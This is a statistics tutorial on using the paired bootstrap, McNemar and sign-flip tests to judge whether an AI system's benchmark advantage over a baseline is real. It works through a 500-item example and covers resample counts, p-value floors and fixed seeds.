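# Testing whether an AI system beats a baseline: the paired bootstrap on per-item accuracy differences, with many sub-tasks

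## What is being compared, and why pair the items?

The paired bootstrap is a statistical procedure for judging whether one system's advantage over another on a shared test could easily be due to chance. In AI research the test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run both a new model, prompt or agent and an existing system (the baseline) on the benchmark, then compare the two percentages. The system with the higher percentage may not be better, because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions and a different selection might have favoured the baseline. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary between selections by resampling the benchmark's questions many times, always keeping the two systems' scores on each question together.

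### One row per item

An item is one test question or case. The raw material of the comparison is a table with a row for every item and a column for each system's score. With right-or-wrong scoring, only four kinds of row can occur:

| Item | New system | Baseline | Per-item delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The per-item delta is the new system's score minus the baseline's on that item. Its average over all items, the mean delta, equals the difference between the two overall scores, so pairing doesn't change the observed advantage, only the estimate of its uncertainty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats pairing as a property of the experiment, with the statistical test chosen afterwards. Pairing requires running both systems on the same items and keeping the item-level scores.

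Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, in ten sub-tasks of 50 each, and the two systems produce these results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system right | 290 | 70 | 360 |
| New system wrong | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Total | 335 | 165 | 500 |

The new system scores 72% and the baseline 67% on the same 500 items. The new system gains 70 items that the baseline got wrong and loses 45 that the baseline got right, so the mean delta is (70 − 45)/500, or +5.0 points. The same two percentages could also come from gaining 25 items and losing none, which would look like a plain improvement, or from gaining 165 and losing 140, which would look more like a trade of one set of abilities for another.

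### These questions, or questions like these

On these exact 500 items the new system got 25 more right, and nobody needs statistics to establish that. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, makes the point formally: unless the items are a sample from something larger, the gap is a fixed quantity and there is no hypothesis to test. Sometimes the exact items really are all that matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving knowledge test with a published list of questions. (Even then, a system that answers differently from run to run adds some noise of its own.)

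Usually, though, people care about the ability behind the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as random draws from a super-population, a hypothetical pool of unlimited questions. Anthropic's plain-language companion to that paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this pool the "question universe". The goal is then to estimate the expected difference between the systems over the whole pool, using the 500 items as a sample.

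Whether two models differ significantly can depend on which kind of accuracy is compared. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the included questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. In NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

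The pool is an idealisation, because benchmark authors write questions or collect them from exams and websites, and rarely sample them at random. "Questions like these" is best read as questions that the same authors could equally well have produced in the same way. The inference does not extend to other kinds of question, however many items the benchmark has.

### The terms of the test

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the expected difference between the systems is zero. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the p-value depends on all of these assumptions. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false,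 but it may also come from a faulty sampling assumption, or from an analyst who ran several comparisons and reported the most flattering one.

By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If the test's assumptions hold, about 5% of comparisons between equally good systems will still give a significant result, which is called a false positive.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that the same test would not reject. Its coverage is how often such intervals would contain the true difference over many repeated studies. The 95% refers to this long-run rate, not to the chance that one particular interval contains the true difference. Power is the probability, before the study begins, that the test will detect a true difference of a stated size.

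Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings of these terms in every group, including researchers with substantial statistical education. One common mistake is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.02 for the new system's lead does not mean that the system has a 98% chance of being better.

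### The variance, paired and unpaired

How far would the mean delta move if the benchmark held a different 500 items from the same pool? Let A be the new system's score on a randomly drawn item and B the baseline's score on that item. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Averaging over n independently drawn items divides this by n:

Var(mean delta) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

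The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If the systems were tested on separate items, the covariance would be zero and the last term would vanish, leaving the unpaired formula. The square root of either variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed mean delta and the true difference.

With right-or-wrong scores, every term comes from the two-by-two table. A system with accuracy p has score variance p(1 − p), which is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 for the new system and 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.2211 for the baseline. The covariance is the share of items both systems get right minus the share expected if their successes were independent. Here it is 0.58 − 0.72 × 0.67 = 0.0976.

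The unpaired calculation adds the two variances to get 0.4227. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.91 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.7 to +10.7, which includes zero, and the p-value is about 0.09. The paired calculation uses the same answers but subtracts twice the covariance, leaving 0.2275. The standard error falls to 2.13 points, the interval runs from about +0.8 to +9.2, which excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.02.

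The paired figure is correct because the unpaired formula assumes a covariance of zero, and the covariance in the table is 0.0976. Wang explains the gain from pairing with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that one student is better.

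Ignoring the pairing here inflates the standard errors so much that a nominal 5% test would give a false positive in fewer than 1% of comparisons, but it also reduces the test's power. Suppose a new study has 500 items and compares two systems that truly differ by five points and whose scores vary together as these do. The paired test would detect the difference about 65% of the time, and the unpaired test about 40%. An unpaired design would need about 930 items for each system to match the paired standard error.

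Comparing the systems' separate error bars by eye is even worse, because two intervals can overlap substantially while a direct test of the difference is significant. The new system's 95% interval runs from 68.1% to 75.9%, and the baseline's from 62.9% to 71.1%. A reader might conclude from this overlap that the systems are indistinguishable, an inference that Greenland and colleagues list among their common misinterpretations.

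The correlation between the systems' scores is their covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, here about 0.46. This is within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic found for frontier models on popular benchmarks. It also fits Wang's rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the running example, the single-system standard errors are 2.01 and 2.10 points, and the paired standard error of the difference is 2.13 points.

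### The 115 items that decide the direction

Both systems get the same 290 of the 500 items right and the same 95 wrong. These 385 items have a delta of zero, so the sum of the deltas comes entirely from the 115 discordant items, which only one system gets right.

McNemar's test, a classical procedure, uses only the discordant items. If the systems were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favor either one, and the expected split would be 57.5 each. The actual split is 70 to 45. The version of the test in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) takes the gap between the two counts, subtracts one as a correction for small samples, squares the result and divides by the number of discordant items. That gives 24²/115, or about 5.0, and a p-value of about 0.025.

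The coin-toss argument can give a significant result with few items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical comparison on 20 instances, in which a repair method fixes eight of the baseline's failures and breaks one of its successes. Nine fair tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to one about 4% of the time, so the result is significant even though the two systems differ on only nine items. Results near the cut-off deserve less trust than the word "significant" suggests. Kotawala describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on more than 10,000 items of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. One standard version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054, which fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

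Items on which the systems agree still affect the size of the advantage. Suppose we added 1,000 easy items that both systems get right. The mean delta would fall from 5.0 points to 1.7, and the standard error would fall by almost the same proportion, from 2.13 to 0.71. Their ratio would stay at about 2.34, so the evidence about which system is better would be unchanged. But a buyer might care much less about a lead of 1.7 points.

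When there is no true difference in accuracy, the variance of the per-item difference equals the share of discordant items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives this result for comparisons between a model and its compressed copy. The two agree on the large majority of items, so the measured difference between them has far less variance than it would if they were tested on independent samples of items.

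### When pairing gains little, and when it is impossible

Pairing reduces the standard error only when the covariance between the two systems' per-item scores is positive. If two systems scored 72% and 67% with unrelated successes, they would disagree on about 213 items instead of 115, and the paired standard error would be 2.91 points, the same as the unpaired one. If they tended to succeed on opposite items, the covariance would be negative. The paired interval would then be wider than the unpaired one, which would be too narrow.

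Pairing also helps little when one system gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right, because a score that hardly varies between items can't covary much with another. If the baseline scores 2% and the system scores 72%, pairing can reduce the variance by at most about 5%, even if the system solves every item the baseline solved. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports both large and small gains from pairing when measuring how accuracy changes on altered images. Under digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance, which reduced the standard error by roughly 40%. On one other image set, the ratio of paired to unpaired variance was 0.87. Under the most extreme recapture conditions, where correctness on the altered images hardly varied, the ratio was close to one and pairing reduced the standard error by less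 than 10%.

Pairing is usually worthwhile when the models have broadly similar ability. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of open-weight models on four benchmarks and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. The ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75 for the middle half of the pairs. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Correlations between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

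An analyst who has only the headline scores cannot pair the items. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run generates item-level results, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the aggregate score. The paper's archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, but item-level results for many benchmarks remain unavailable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had to use average scores for this reason.

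If an analyst knows only that two systems scored 72% and 67% on the same 500 items, the systems could have disagreed on anywhere from 25 to 305 items. Kotawala gives the corresponding limits on the correlation between their per-item results, which are about −0.44 and 0.89 for these scores. The standard error of the difference could therefore be anything from 0.97 to 3.49 points, and the interval could be as narrow as +3.1 to +6.9 or as wide as −1.8 to +11.8. The unpaired interval is a reasonable fallback, and it is cautious as long as the correlation is positive, as it nearly always seems to be between language models.

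A single extra number would remove the guesswork. Miller shows that the paired standard error follows from the two separate ones and the correlation:

SE(paired) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation].

With standard errors of 2.01 and 2.10 points and a correlation of 0.46, this formula gives 2.13 points, the same as the full calculation. A developer who cannot release item-level results can still publish the correlation alongside the scores.

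## How does the paired bootstrap work, step by step?

The standard error of 2.13 points in the running example came from a formula. The paired bootstrap reaches the same figure by simulation. An analyst can't draw thousands of fresh 500-item benchmarks from the pool of possible questions to see how much the mean delta moves, so the analyst draws them from the 500 items already in hand. Efron (1979) introduced the general method in *Bootstrap Methods*. It treats the observed sample as if it were the whole population, and uses the variation among new samples of the same size drawn from it to estimate the variation between real samples.

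### The procedure

1. Put both systems' scores in a table with one row per item, n rows in all, and compute the observed mean delta.
2. Draw n row numbers at random with replacement, so that some rows come up several times and others not at all.
3. Take those rows for both systems and recompute the mean delta.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, keeping every resampled mean delta. B is usually in the thousands.
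5. Sort the B values and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the two ends of the 95% percentile interval.

The standard deviation of the B values is the bootstrap standard error.

Without replacement, every resample would contain the same items in a different order, and the mean delta would never change. With replacement, a resample of 500 contains about 316 distinct items on average, and the rest are repeats. Step 3 uses the same row numbers for both systems because separate draws would remove the covariance that pairing exploits. For a plain average, resampling the per-item deltas directly gives the same result and is quicker.

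### Eight deltas by hand

Suppose a tiny test has eight items with deltas +1, 0, +1, −1, 0, +1, 0, +1. The new system wins four items and loses one, so the mean delta is 3/8, or 0.375. Three redraws might look like this:

| Items drawn | Deltas | Mean delta |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 1, 1, 4, 8, 5, 3 | +1, 0, +1, +1, −1, +1, 0, +1 | 0.50 |
| 4, 2, 6, 4, 7, 5, 1, 2 | −1, 0, +1, −1, 0, 0, +1, 0 | 0.00 |
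| 8, 6, 3, 5, 8, 1, 2, 6 | +1, +1, +1, 0, +1, +1, 0, +1 | 0.75 |

Much of the difference between the three redraws comes from item 4, the only loss, which appears once in the first, twice in the second and never in the third.

Eight items can be redrawn in 8⁸ = 16,777,216 equally likely ways, few enough to compute the results exactly. The mean delta has a standard deviation of 0.246 across these redraws. The 95% interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, runs from −0.125 to +0.875 and so includes zero. The new system ties or trails the baseline in 10.6% of the redraws.

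The formula gives the same standard error. The variance of the eight deltas is 31/64, and dividing by eight and taking the square root gives 0.246. For a mean this agreement is exact, apart from simulation noise when B is finite. (Many software packages divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance, which would give 0.263 here. With 500 items the two versions differ by about 0.1%.)

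### The running example

In the 500-item comparison, each draw has a 14% chance of picking one of the 70 items that only the new system got right and a 9% chance of picking one of the 45 that only the baseline got right. The other 77% of the time, it picks an item with a delta of zero. The variance of one draw is 0.14 + 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.2275, which matches the paired formula, so the standard error is again 2.13 points.

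When the number of resamples, B, is large, the percentile interval runs from +0.8 to +9.2 points, which matches the interval from the formula. The new system leads in about 98.9% of the resamples.

### Two p-values from the same resamples

Analysts use two different calculations to turn the resamples into a p-value.

The sign-change p-value is the share of resamples in which the new system's lead disappears. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) proposed a rule of this kind, which draws about 1,000 resamples and concludes with 95% significance that a system is better if it wins at least 95% of them. *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2014) points out that this method checks whether a confidence interval for the difference contains zero, without ever simulating the null hypothesis.

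To compute the re-centred p-value, the analyst simulates the null hypothesis by subtracting the observed mean delta from every resampled one, which centres the distribution on zero. The analyst then counts the values at least as far from zero as the observed delta. *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) uses a one-sided version, which counts the resamples whose delta is at least about twice the observed delta.

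In the running example, the observed deltas sum to 25. The sign-change method counts resamples with a sum of 0 or less, and the one-sided re-centred method counts those with a sum of 50 or more. Both cut-offs are 25 from the centre of the distribution, so the two shares are equal if the distribution is symmetric. It is very nearly symmetric here, and each share is about 1.1%. For a two-sided test, doubling the sign-change share gives p = 0.021, and counting both tails of the re-centred distribution gives p = 0.022.

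The two ways of computing the p-value can disagree when the bootstrap distribution is skewed. Suppose the new system won five of the 500 items and lost none. A resample shows no lead only if it misses all five items, which happens 0.7% of the time. The re-centred method instead counts resamples with a lead of ten or more, twice the observed five. These occur 3.1% of the time, because the distribution has a longer upper tail. The same resamples therefore give a one-sided p-value of either 0.007 or 0.031. If each of the five items were equally likely to favour either system, all five would favour the new one 3.1% of the time, so the re-centred p-value is more believable here.

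The treatment of ties and the choice of threshold can also change the verdict of the sign-change method. Ties are rare with a finely graded metric but common with right-or-wrong scores, and they should count against the claimed winner. In the toy example, the new system is behind in 4.3% of resamples and exactly level in another 6.3%, so an analyst who counted only the losses would call four wins against one loss significant at the one-sided 5% level. If either system could be declared the winner, requiring a win in 95% of resamples gives a false positive in about 10% of comparisons between equal systems. The rule that matches a 95% interval requires one system to win at least 97.5% of resamples.

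BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") intervals adjust the percentile interval for skew by moving its two cut-offs in the sorted resamples. How far they move depends on how much the share of resampled deltas below the observed one differs from half, and on an "acceleration" term, which reflects how the standard error changes with the true value. For a mean, the acceleration depends on the skewness of the per-item deltas. In the running example, the cut-offs move only to about the 2.54th and 97.54th percentiles, which leaves the interval at +0.8 to +9.2.

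### Sign-flip and McNemar tests

The sign-flip permutation test, known in machine translation as approximate randomization, uses every item exactly once in each round. For each item, it swaps the two systems' scores with probability 1/2. A swap reverses the sign of the item's delta, so +1 becomes −1 and 0 stays 0. After thousands of rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the mean delta is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

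The null hypothesis behind the swap is that the labels "new" and "baseline" are interchangeable on every item. This is stronger than the bootstrap's null hypothesis, which is only that the expected scores are equal. For example, with graded scores, the new system could gain 0.1 on nine items in ten and lose 0.9 on the tenth. The expected difference is zero, so the bootstrap's null hypothesis is true, but the labels are not interchangeable. With right-or-wrong scores, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because the expected difference is zero only if +1 and −1 are equally likely, and swapping the labels then leaves the distribution of differences unchanged.

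McNemar's test has the same null hypothesis but needs no simulation, because the distribution of coin tosses is known. Without the small-sample correction, the test divides the gap of 25 between wins and losses by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis, √115 ≈ 10.7. This gives z = 2.33 and p = 0.020.

An exact version uses the binomial distribution. Its p-value is twice the probability that fair coin tosses would give the losing system its observed number of wins or fewer. *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (O'Connor, 2018) teaches this method for comparing classifiers. For 45 wins out of 115, p = 0.025. With enough rounds, the sign-flip test on accuracy gives the same answer, because only the discordant items can change sign.

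| Method, two-sided | p-value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Paired formula (z = 2.34) | 0.019 |
| McNemar's z (2.33) | 0.020 |
| Bootstrap, sign changes doubled | 0.021 |
| Bootstrap, re-centred | 0.022 |
| Exact McNemar, or sign-flip | 0.025 |

A difference in the third decimal place is not a good reason to choose one of these methods over another. The choice matters much more when there are very few discordant items. In the toy example, where those items split four to one, the exact test gives p = 0.375, while the two bootstrap methods give 0.20 and 0.21.

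### How the tests compare on real systems

Koehn needed a bootstrap because the usual standard-error formula does not apply to BLEU, a translation metric that measures how many word sequences a system's output shares with a reference translation. The formula is for averages, and BLEU combines counts from the whole test set rather than averaging sentence scores.

To check the method, Koehn trained the same kind of translation system on several European languages and ran each version on 30,000 aligned sentences from the European Parliament. Koehn treated the scores on all 30,000 as the true scores, then divided the sentences into test sets of 100, 300, 600 and 3,000 and ran the paired bootstrap on each for nine pairs of systems. The Spanish system, for example, was better than the Danish one by 2.0 BLEU points on the full set. The method detected this in 31% of the 100-sentence test sets, 65%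 of the 300-sentence sets, 96% of the 600-sentence sets and all of the 3,000-sentence sets. For a pair only 0.5 points apart, the method reached the right conclusion on 12% of the 300-sentence sets, the wrong one on 1%, and no conclusion on the rest.

Across the whole experiment, when a system won between 95% and 98% of the resamples, it was truly better 98% of the time, compared with 95% of the time when it won between 90% and 95%. Koehn concluded that the method is conservative. But eight of the nine pairs had a true gap of at least 1.5 points, which left few chances for a wrong conclusion. The experiment could not show how often the method finds a difference between equally good systems.

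Riezler and Maxwell (2005) studied that question in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*. They built six variants of a translation system that differed only in redundant features and should have been equally good, then compared the first variant with each of the others using a re-centred bootstrap and approximate randomization. The bootstrap's p-values were about half as large as those from approximate randomization. Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap was more prone to false positives, a finding that later researchers often cited.

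Graham and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison. As published, the bootstrap algorithm combined re-centring with absolute values in a way that counted only one tail, while the randomization test counted both. Doubling the bootstrap's p-values puts the two on the same footing:

| Variants compared | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
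| Bootstrap, as published | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Bootstrap, doubled | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.026 |

The apparent difference between the tests almost disappears. Even the randomization test gives p-values of 0.05 or less for four of the five supposedly equal pairs in the table. The variants may not have been quite equal. All five comparisons also share one variant and one test set, so they amount to far fewer than five independent trials.

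Riezler and Maxwell also quote a still-valid warning from Noreen's textbook on computer-intensive tests. Re-centring assumes that the resampled distribution has the right shape and only needs shifting. If the shape is wrong, as it might be with skewed data, the test can reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone.

Graham and colleagues then compared the tests on systems from a 2012 translation competition. They used human ratings, more than 140,000 before quality filtering, to decide which systems were better. They applied Koehn's paired bootstrap, a re-centred bootstrap and approximate randomization to 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems and 55 pairs of English-to-Spanish systems, with four automatic metrics. At the 0.05 level, all three tests agreed with the human verdicts equally often for every metric in both directions. The choice of metric and language direction mattered far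 more. The best combination of test and metric agreed with the human verdict on 82% of the Spanish-to-English pairs but only 62% of the English-to-Spanish pairs, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Smucker, Allan and Carterette had reached a similar result for search engines in 2007. They compared five tests on systems submitted to TREC, a long-running series of retrieval competitions, and found little practical difference between the randomization test, the bootstrap and the paired t-test.

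Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the bootstrap in a way that allowed for more close comparisons between parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. In their experiment, which O'Connor's lecture reproduces, they treated a corpus of 24,000 sentences as the entire population, so they knew which parser in each pair was truly better. They then drew random test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. Of 942 comparisons with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, 92% favoured the better parser. When they instead tested parsers on one section of the *Wall Street Journal* and checked them on a corpus of more varied English, only 48% of comparisons in the same p-value range favoured the better parser.

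### Does a plain mean need a bootstrap?

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for most language-model evaluations. When the score is an average over many independent questions, the central limit theorem makes that average roughly normal, and the closed formula gives its standard error. Miller makes an exception when "a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used".

For plain accuracy this is right. The bootstrap standard error in the running example is the closed formula's value plus some simulation noise. In Efron's simplest example, a sample of zeros and ones, algebra shows that the bootstrap variance equals the textbook formula, so no resampling is needed. *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* (2012), a blog post responding to Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, also uses the closed formula when the score is a simple average. The bootstrap doesn't make up for a small sample either,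 because it can only draw from the same few items.

The exceptions are common, though. One is F1, a standard score for tasks such as extracting names from documents. In its pooled form it is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct extractions over the whole test, FP the spurious ones and FN the missed ones. Pooled F1 adds up the counts before dividing, so it is not an average of item scores and there are no per-item deltas to redraw. The analyst instead redraws documents, adds up each system's counts over them, computes the two F1 scores and subtracts. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues stored the counts for each sentence in advance, so they never had to rerun the metric itself. An earlier paper, *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (2000), reports that many common tests for recall, precision and F-score wrongly assumed independence and so missed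 real differences, and it recommends alternatives that include randomization tests.

Ratios also need a bootstrap interval. In the running example, the new system makes 140 errors and the baseline 165, a reduction of 15%. Computing this reduction in each of the existing resamples and reading off the percentiles gives an interval from about 3% to 26%. The interval extends slightly further below the estimate than above it, which a symmetric "plus or minus" would not show. The same loop works for a difference in median completion time.

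Even for these metrics a formula often exists. In a reply to the blog post, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick noted that BLEU is approximately normal on large test sets, apart from a complication in its penalty for short output, and suggested that a conventional test might then be good enough. But someone has to derive a variance formula for each metric, whereas the bootstrap needs only code that computes the metric. The formula also depends on how the items were sampled. Miller supplies one for questions that come in related groups, but a benchmark with several overlapping kinds of group may have no convenient formula. The analyst then has to design redraws that imitate how the items were collected.

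For plain accuracy, the formula is also a good check on bootstrap code. If the code gave a standard error of 2.91 points instead of 2.13 for the running example, it would probably be drawing separate items for the two systems.

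## How many resamples are enough, and what does a fixed seed do?

Raising B, the number of resamples, reduces Monte Carlo error, the variation that comes from drawing a finite number of random resamples. Because of this error, two analysts with the same 500 items but different random draws will get slightly different intervals and p-values. A larger B cannot make up for having few items. Even a million resamples would leave the running example's standard error at 2.13 points, and halving it would take about 2,000 items.

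### The size of the Monte Carlo error

A bootstrap p-value is a share of resamples, so its Monte Carlo error follows the usual formula for a share:

SE(p-value) = √[p(1 − p)/B].

The ends of a percentile interval vary too. If the resampled mean deltas are roughly normal, the Monte Carlo error of each end is about 2.7 bootstrap standard errors divided by √B. The factor is this large because few resamples fall near the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

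| Resamples (B) | Error of a p-value of 0.05 | Error of each interval end, running example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.40 points |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 points |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.06 points |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.02 points |

One item in 500 is worth 0.2 points, so the ends of the running example's interval can only move in steps of that size. With 1,000 resamples, the lower end would be +0.8 in only about 40% of analyses, and mostly +0.6 or +1.0 in the rest. With 10,000 resamples, it would be +0.8 in about 90% of analyses.

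The p-value formula applies to a count over both tails. Counting sign changes in one tail and doubling the share also doubles the share's error. In the running example with 1,000 resamples, this method has an error of 0.0065, compared with 0.0046 for the re-centred method. Both errors are small enough here, because the p-value of about 0.02 is several such errors below 0.05.

### 1,000 or 10,000?

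In 1993 Efron and Robert Tibshirani considered 200 resamples enough for a standard error and 1,000 enough for a confidence interval. They combined Monte Carlo error with sampling error. On that view 1,000 is plenty, since a Monte Carlo error of 0.18 points raises a sampling error of 2.13 points to only 2.14.

In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) prefers to take the data as given and consider only Monte Carlo error, because two people analysing the same data should not get substantially different answers. He wants a 95% chance that a one-sided p-value of 2.5% comes out between 2.25% and 2.75%, which takes about 15,000 resamples. He recommends using 10,000 routinely and more when the result is borderline.

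Hesterberg acknowledges that a small B need not harm an interval's coverage, since intervals that are too short and too long roughly balance. But using a small B is like tossing a coin to decide between a 94% and a 96% interval. There is little reason to accept this arbitrariness for benchmark scores, because resampling reuses stored scores. With 500 items, 10,000 resamples take five million table look-ups and no further calls to either system.

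For skewed statistics, the factor of 2.7 may be wrong, and Hesterberg suggests bootstrapping the bootstrap, which means treating the B resampled values as a data set, redrawing from them many times, and measuring how much each percentile varies. In an example on telephone repair times, 10,000 resamples gave an interval from 10.09 to 25.40, with a Monte Carlo error of 0.066 at the lower end and 0.141 at the upper.

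Recent AI papers often use fewer than 10,000 resamples. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses 1,000 paired resamples to compare ways of training small language models. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) uses 2,000 resamples of 49 pairs of prompts. One of its intervals for a difference in accuracy is wide, from 0.047 to 0.275, because there are only 49 pairs. By the rule above, the Monte Carlo error of each endpoint is only about 0.003, so 2,000 resamples were enough to show that the interval excludes zero.

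### The smallest possible p-value

The share of resamples at least as extreme as the observed delta can be zero. A p-value of zero would mean that chance could never produce this result, which no finite simulation can establish. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) recommends (b + 1)/(B + 1) instead, where b is the number of simulated values at least as extreme as the observed one and B is the total number of simulated values.

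The added one counts the observed result. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed delta comes from the same distribution as the B simulated deltas, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. Its chance of being the most extreme is 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest possible p-value. This argument applies to the sign-flip test, whose simulated deltas follow the null distribution. A re-centred bootstrap only approximates that distribution, but adding one still prevents a p-value of zero. Doubling a one-sided share to get a two-sided p-value raises the minimum to 2/(B + 1).

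For a single test, the adjustment hardly matters. With 1,000 simulations and a cut-off of 0.05, the plain share gives a false positive in 5.1% of comparisons instead of 5%. With many tests, the plain share can be badly misleading. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero. These would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests, because multiplying zero by the number of tests still gives zero.

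With one added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, using too few resamples does not cause extra false positives, but it can make real differences impossible to detect. The smallest possible p-value with B resamples is 1/(B + 1), and the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the number of tests, m, to give m/(B + 1). With ten sub-tasks, B must be at least 199 for any of them to be significant at 0.05, however large the advantage, since 10/200 = 0.05.

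At B = 199, one extreme resample is enough to make a sub-task fail. Suppose unlimited resampling would give a sub-task a p-value of 0.002, or 0.02 after correction. It would fail about a third of the time with 199 resamples and almost never with 10,000. For a p-value close to the corrected cut-off of 0.005, meeting Hesterberg's 10% target would require about 76,000 resamples.

Kong and Li trained simple classifiers to read the correct label from the internal states of three language models, and compared each classifier with 1,000 versions trained on shuffled labels. No shuffled version matched the real one on the main measure for any of the three models. Each p-value was therefore 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and became 0.003 after correction for three tests. These are the smallest values the design allowed, so the evidence could be much stronger than they indicate.

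### Nine models on MMLU

A re-analysis of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, probably hit the same limit. In *evalci*, a paper presenting a Python library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) tested all 36 pairs of nine models on 14,042 questions. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas constructed right-or-wrong results to match them and used an unpaired permutation test, then adjusted for the 36 tests with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni.

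Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. They measured 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas treats three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps, because a paired test would probably be more powerful. The limit may be loose, since all three gaps would be significant if each pair's item scores had a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of frontier models.

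The other five gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 points, yet all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. They cannot all be equally strong evidence. By the unpaired formula, a 6.2-point gap on this many questions has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The floor would explain the identical values, because 0.0036 is 36 times 1/10,000, which is what the floor would be with about 10,000 resamples. Chandrahas gives the formula for the floor but not the resample count, so this explanation is an inference, though a strong one. The floor can also affect results with p-values above it, because Holm's method never gives a weaker result a smaller adjusted p-value than a stronger one. A table would be clearer if it marked such values as "at most 0.0036, limited by the number of resamples".

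### What a fixed seed secures

Computers draw resamples with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed and algorithm always give the same sequence, according to the Scientific Python blog. Publishing the resampling seed therefore lets others reproduce an interval exactly, provided they also have the same scores, code and software version. The rows must also be in the same order, because the seed determines which row numbers are drawn, regardless of the items in those rows.

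A fixed seed hides Monte Carlo error without reducing it, because every rerun gives the same result. In the running example, if an analyst used 1,000 resamples and got +0.6 for the lower end of the interval, rerunning with the same seed would give +0.6 every time, although unlimited resampling would give +0.8. Fixing the seed also doesn't show whether the new system would still lead on other items, after answering the same items again, or after another training run.

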